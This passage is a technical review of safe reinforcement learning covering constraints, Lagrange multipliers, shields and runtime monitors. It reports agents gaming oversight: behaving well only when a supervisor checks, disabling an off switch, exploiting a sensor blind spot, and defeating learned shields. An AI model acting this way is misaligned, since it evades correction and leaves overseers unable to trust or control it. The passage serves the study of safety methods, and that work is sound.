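Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that designers should use constraints whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. A penalty coefficient sets a trade-off between the task and the requirement, so it only indirectly determines how well the model meets the requirement. Lowering the coefficient relaxes the requirement but can look like routine tuning, while raising a stated limit is a visible change that other people can question.

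They tested this on a classifier, without reinforcement learning, and required its average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70%. They tried 20 values spread over six orders of magnitude, first as fixed penalty coefficients and then as step sizes for the Lagrange multiplier. None of the coefficients came within one percentage point of the target, while 15 of the step sizes did. The Lagrangian method was 84% accurate at the target, compared with 74% for the closest coefficient that met the requirement. The researchers acknowledge that a finer search would probably have found a good coefficient, so the result concerns how much searching each method needs.

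The five step sizes that failed were too small for the multiplier to grow quickly enough. That could be a serious problem when policies differ only slightly in risk. The slipping robot needed a penalty of about 489 before it would choose a route with a 1% risk over one with a 2% risk. If the designers instead set a limit of 1%, they don't have to know that number, but training still has to reach it. The quick route exceeds the limit by only 0.01, so with η = 1 the multiplier needs 48,900 rounds to reach 489.

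With a larger step size, the multiplier reaches a suitable value sooner but swings more widely. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) attribute violations during training to these swings. The standard update reacts only to the accumulated excess cost, so it responds late and then overshoots. They added one term for the current excess and another for how fast the cost is changing, as engineers do in cruise control. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), which presents a set of benchmark tasks, reports that an algorithm with such terms entered strongly unsafe territory less often. On its speed-limit task, the plain Lagrangian version of a standard algorithm reduced cost by 98% and reward by 45%. Costs swung much more in navigation tasks, which are more random. Oscillation remains a recognised problem, according to *Augmented Lagrangian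 Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), whose method learns a separate multiplier for each state.

### An average limit and a hard cap

The limit d applies to an expectation, so with d = 0.1 the robot could enter the forbidden cell once in every ten deliveries, or ten times in one delivery out of a hundred. Both average 0.1, though the difference might matter a lot to people working near that cell. A hard cap would apply to each episode separately.

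*On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) also shows that the only optimal policy under a limit on average cost may violate Bellman's principle of optimality, which says that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. What the agent is allowed to do now can depend on how much cost it would have incurred if events had gone differently. Limits on each individual run avoid this problem.

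Setting d = 0 in principle turns the average into a cap, since costs are never negative and can average zero only if violations have probability zero. But no policy can have a cost strictly below 0, so Slater's condition fails. This does no harm for the delivery robot, whose multiplier rises to 4 and stays there. For the slipping robot, whose safest route still has a 1% risk, the multiplier rises forever. Ramirez and colleagues suggest treating such endless growth as a sign that the agent cannot meet the limit. *ROSARL*'s comparison with constrained algorithms showed that a zero limit does not guarantee zero violations in practice either.

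### What a separate cost leaves out

The cost still includes only what the monitor detects. With the floor sensor that misses one edge of the cell, crossing along that edge has a return of 7 and a measured cost of 0. The robot now switches to the edge when the multiplier reaches only about 1, the difference in return between going straight through and crossing at the edge. The measured cost then meets the limit even though the robot enters the cell on every delivery.

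The multiplier then becomes misleading. According to the 2025 survey, a high multiplier at the optimum means the agent is giving up a lot of reward to reduce the cost. A low one would normally mean that the agent can obey the constraint without giving up much reward, but here it is low because the robot has found a way round the sensor. Similarly, Osei's cost for covering dirt would have stayed at zero for dirt pushed under furniture.

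### Shields

Blocking unsafe actions avoids the need to choose how large a penalty should be. A shield is a monitor that checks each action before the agent carries it out and blocks the unsafe ones. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues introduced shields to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). They build a shield from a safety rule in temporal logic and a simplified model of the environment.

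Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain how to compute a shield with an absolute guarantee. The method treats the environment as an opponent in a game:

1. Mark every state that breaks the rule as unsafe.
2. Mark a state as dangerous if, whatever the agent does there, the environment can respond in a way that leads to an unsafe or dangerous state.
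3. Repeat step 2 until there are no more states to mark.
4. In each remaining state, allow only the actions that are certain to lead to another unmarked state.

The result is a list of permitted actions for every safe state, and computing it takes time proportional to the size of the model.

Because the marking works backwards from the violation, a shield can intervene well before it. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and must stay open for at least three seconds to limit wear. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since the next three seconds could add 6 litres with no outflow. An override would do nothing until the tank was full. A shield with a correct model acts when the agent tries to open the valve, so it avoids the delay that drove up the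 penalty in Thomas and colleagues' analysis.

Requiring absolute safety can be too restrictive. If a gust of wind could push a drone into a building, a shield that assumes the worst possible wind forbids the drone from flying anywhere near buildings. Könighofer and colleagues therefore also describe shields that allow an action if the agent could still keep the probability of a violation within the next h steps at or below a threshold, ε.

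Despite this guarantee, the total risk can exceed the designers' limit. In one example, an agent makes four moves and can choose a risky action each time, with a 10% chance of disaster. The designers want a total risk of at most 10%. The shield permits the risky action at every step, because an agent that took it once and then played safe would stay within the limit. An agent that takes it all four times has a 34% chance of disaster. A stricter shield could keep track of past risks, but such shields are harder to compute and forbid actions because of dangers that have already passed.

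In a test with a simulated delivery drone, each cell of the map had a 5% chance of wind blowing the drone off course. Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest and narrowest path between the buildings. With ε at 3% or 5%, it kept slightly further from the walls, learned faster and got more reward. With ε at 0, it flew all the way around the buildings and ended with a lower reward.

### Which action gets the reward

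A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. In the first case, it gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. In the second, it lets the agent choose freely and replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. The second kind works with almost any learning algorithm, but unlike the first, it requires a rule for which action to credit with the reward when the environment responds to a different action from the one the agent chose.

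The 2022 survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes four answers. Suppose the delivery robot chooses to enter the forbidden cell, but the shield sends it around the cell instead, and it gets a return of 4.

- The chosen action gets the reward. The robot learns that "enter the cell" is worth 4, the same as going round, and has no reason to stop choosing it.
- The chosen action gets the reward minus a penalty. The robot learns to prefer going round.
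- The executed action gets the reward. The robot learns the true value of going round and learns nothing about entering.
- The robot learns from both the penalised choice and the executed action.

Könighofer and colleagues recommend tying the reward to the executed action. According to the survey, this suits algorithms that can learn from actions their own policy did not choose, but may suit others less well.

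The choice matters most if someone later removes the shield. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, first published in 2022, tested this with a two-player version of the video game Snake. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained one agent without a shield, one with a strict shield, and one with a strict shield that also sent it a reward of −100 for each blocked action. This is how many games each agent then won, out of 1,000:

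| Training | Shield removed | Shield kept |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Shield with −100 per blocked action | 776 | 919 |

The agent that had always trained with a shield performed worst without one, because it had never experienced a collision. The penalty closed less than half of the gap. With the shield in place, all three agents performed about equally well. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) found a clearer benefit from training with the shield, since an agent that gets a shield only after training may have learned a strategy that the shield keeps interrupting. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training even if the agent was punished for unsafe choices, because punishment doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids them.

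### The model behind the guarantee

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded agent can break the rule only after the environment does something the model did not allow for. Könighofer and colleagues likewise point out that a shield can keep a drone out of every state labelled "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system recognises an obstacle. If the delivery robot's shield relies on the floor sensor, it stops the robot from driving straight in but lets it cross along the edge.

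Researchers have tried to relax the need for a known model of the environment, but their methods then need enough good data about it. *ProSh* (2025) needs no model, but its guarantee depends on how accurately it estimates future risk, and those estimates may be poor early in training. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a range of possible models, and its performance bounds account for the mismatch between those models and the real environment.

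### WiseML: blocking and penalising together

*A Runtime Monitoring Framework to Enforce Invariants on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Mallozzi, Castellano and colleagues, 2019) presents WiseML, which combines a shield with a penalty for trying to break a rule. Designers write each rule using a standard pattern, such as "A never happens" or "A must come before B", and software turns it into a monitor. If a proposed action would break a rule, a "safety envelope" around the agent blocks it, lowers the agent's reward, and either substitutes a specified action or asks the agent for another.

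The researchers tested it on random grids with two rooms, a door, a light switch and pools of water in which the agent could drown. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 10 for drowning, 0.005 for each step and 0.1 for each blocked attempt. The penalty for blocked attempts can be small because a blocked agent gains nothing from the violation, whereas without the block a penalty of 0.1 would deter very little.

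They trained agents with and without WiseML on 30 grids of each of five sizes, ten times per grid, for 3,000 runs in all.

| Grid size | Runs that learned the task with WiseML | Without WiseML | Average drownings per successful run without WiseML |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 96% | 78% | 4,484 |
| 9 × 9 | 91% | 48% | 8,302 |
| 11 × 11 | 81% | 33% | 5,970 |
| 13 × 13 | 55% | 9% | 2,664 |
| 15 × 15 | 66% | 2% | 3,053 |

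No agent drowned with WiseML. Where both kinds of agent learned the task, those with WiseML learned it 39% to 55% faster. On the largest grids, however, a 2% success rate means only six successful runs.

Some of the faster learning came from WiseML doing part of the task for the agent, not from safety. Two of the five rules made the envelope turn on the light when the agent found the switch and open the door when the agent reached it, and both are steps towards the goal. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this help from the effects of blocking and the penalty. Mallozzi and colleagues also assume that the agent perceives its environment perfectly, and they tested the envelope only during training.

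### Agents whose actions are modified

An agent behind a shield might learn to work around it. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this depends on how the agent learns. They define a modified-action Markov decision process, which adds one item to the usual list:

(S, A, P_S, P_A, R, γ).

P_S gives the transitions, as Pr did before. The new term, P_A(a | π, s), is the probability that the environment carries out action a when an agent with policy π is in state s. In an ordinary MDP, this is the probability that π assigns to a in s. With a shield, it is zero for every blocked action. P_A can depend on the whole policy, so the model also covers a supervisor who inspects how the agent would behave in other states.

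They compared four learning rules. Three keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step they move the estimate for the executed action towards

reward + γQ(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state. The rules differ only in which next action, a′, they use:

- Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimate, whether or not a supervisor would allow it.
- Virtual Sarsa uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy, again ignoring any supervisor.
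- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that the environment really carries out next.

The fourth, an evolution strategy, keeps no such estimates. It tries out whole policies and favours those with the highest total reward.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best if nobody modified the agent's actions. The modifications don't affect these agents' estimates, so the agents have no incentive to evade the supervisor. Empirical Sarsa, when it converges, accounts for future modifications but not the present one, so it may steer towards states where the supervisor interferes less. The evolution strategy can do this too, and can also shape its policy to avoid triggering the supervisor.

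The proofs for the first two rules require the agent to keep taking every action in every state. A shield that always blocks an action breaks this condition, so the estimate for that action stays the same.

### Three tests of supervision

In the first experiment, an agent chose between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality. Completing the task honestly earned 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earned 1 and 3. If the agent entered reality, a supervisor first simulated its policy. If the policy exploited the flaw in simulation, the supervisor aborted the real task, for −3 points. To ensure exploration, the environment reversed the agent's initial choice 10% of the time. All 100 training runs for each algorithm gave the same policies. The last column follows from the rewards:

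| Algorithm | Initial choice | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

The evolution strategy produced an agent that behaved well when the supervisor checked and exploited the flaw at other times. An honest agent would have earned 1.8. Langlois and Everitt consider the agents with the lowest reward arguably preferable, because they make the faulty reward obvious to the supervisor.

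The other two experiments used small grids. In one, a supervisor sometimes stopped the agent on its way to a goal unless it first disabled an off switch. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled it. In the other, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, and the other two algorithms avoided it. An agent that ignores changes to its actions is easier to supervise, but it also fails to avoid things that impair it, such as the whisky.

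### The learning rule and the monitor

These results are relevant to how agents game a monitor. All four learning rules use the reward, so they all respond when the monitor overrides it. Blocking changes only which actions the agent carries out, and some of the rules don't account for that.

Suppose the delivery robot with the incomplete floor sensor has learned by Q-learning, without a monitor, that going straight through the cell is worth 8 and crossing along the edge is worth 7. If the designers then add an override, the robot switches to the edge, as before. If they instead add a shield at the start of the route and credit only the executed action, the estimate for the straight route stays at 8, so the robot keeps choosing that route and the shield keeps sending it round the cell. An evolution strategy would soon find that policies using the edge earn more than policies that the shield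 turns back.

A penalty for blocked attempts, as in WiseML, puts the monitor's verdict back into the reward. The Q-learning robot would then lower its estimate for the straight route and might move to the edge. The same penalty helped the Snake agent cope without its shield, so designers have to decide whether they worry more about an agent gaming the monitor or depending on the shield. Dropping flagged answers from a language model's training is also meant to keep the verdict out of the reward, although the model has already written the answers by then.

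Learned shields can also fail if the agent learns to produce inputs that defeat the action filter, as happened in a 2018 study by Saunders and colleagues that Langlois and Everitt cite.

The table compares the four methods. The guarantees assume that the monitor makes no mistakes.

| Method | What designers must know in advance | What it guarantees | Effect of a missed violation |
|---|---|---|---|
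| Permanent override | How little the agent might earn by obeying, and how long before detection it can commit itself to a violation | With a low enough ζ, the optimal policy obeys wherever it can be sure of doing so; nothing about behaviour during training | The agent keeps the task reward, so training reinforces the violation |
| Additive penalty | How much the agent could gain from a violation | The same, if the penalty outweighs that gain | The same as for an override |
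| Separate cost | The acceptable average cost, d | The optimal policy's expected cost is at most d; single episodes and policies during training can exceed it | The measured cost stays low, the agent keeps the reward, and the multiplier may settle too low |
| Blocking | A model of everything in the environment that affects the rule | No violations in training or use while the model holds and the shield stays on, or a limited risk at each decision if the shield is probabilistic | The action goes ahead and earns its reward; whether the agent seeks out such actions depends partly on its learning rule |
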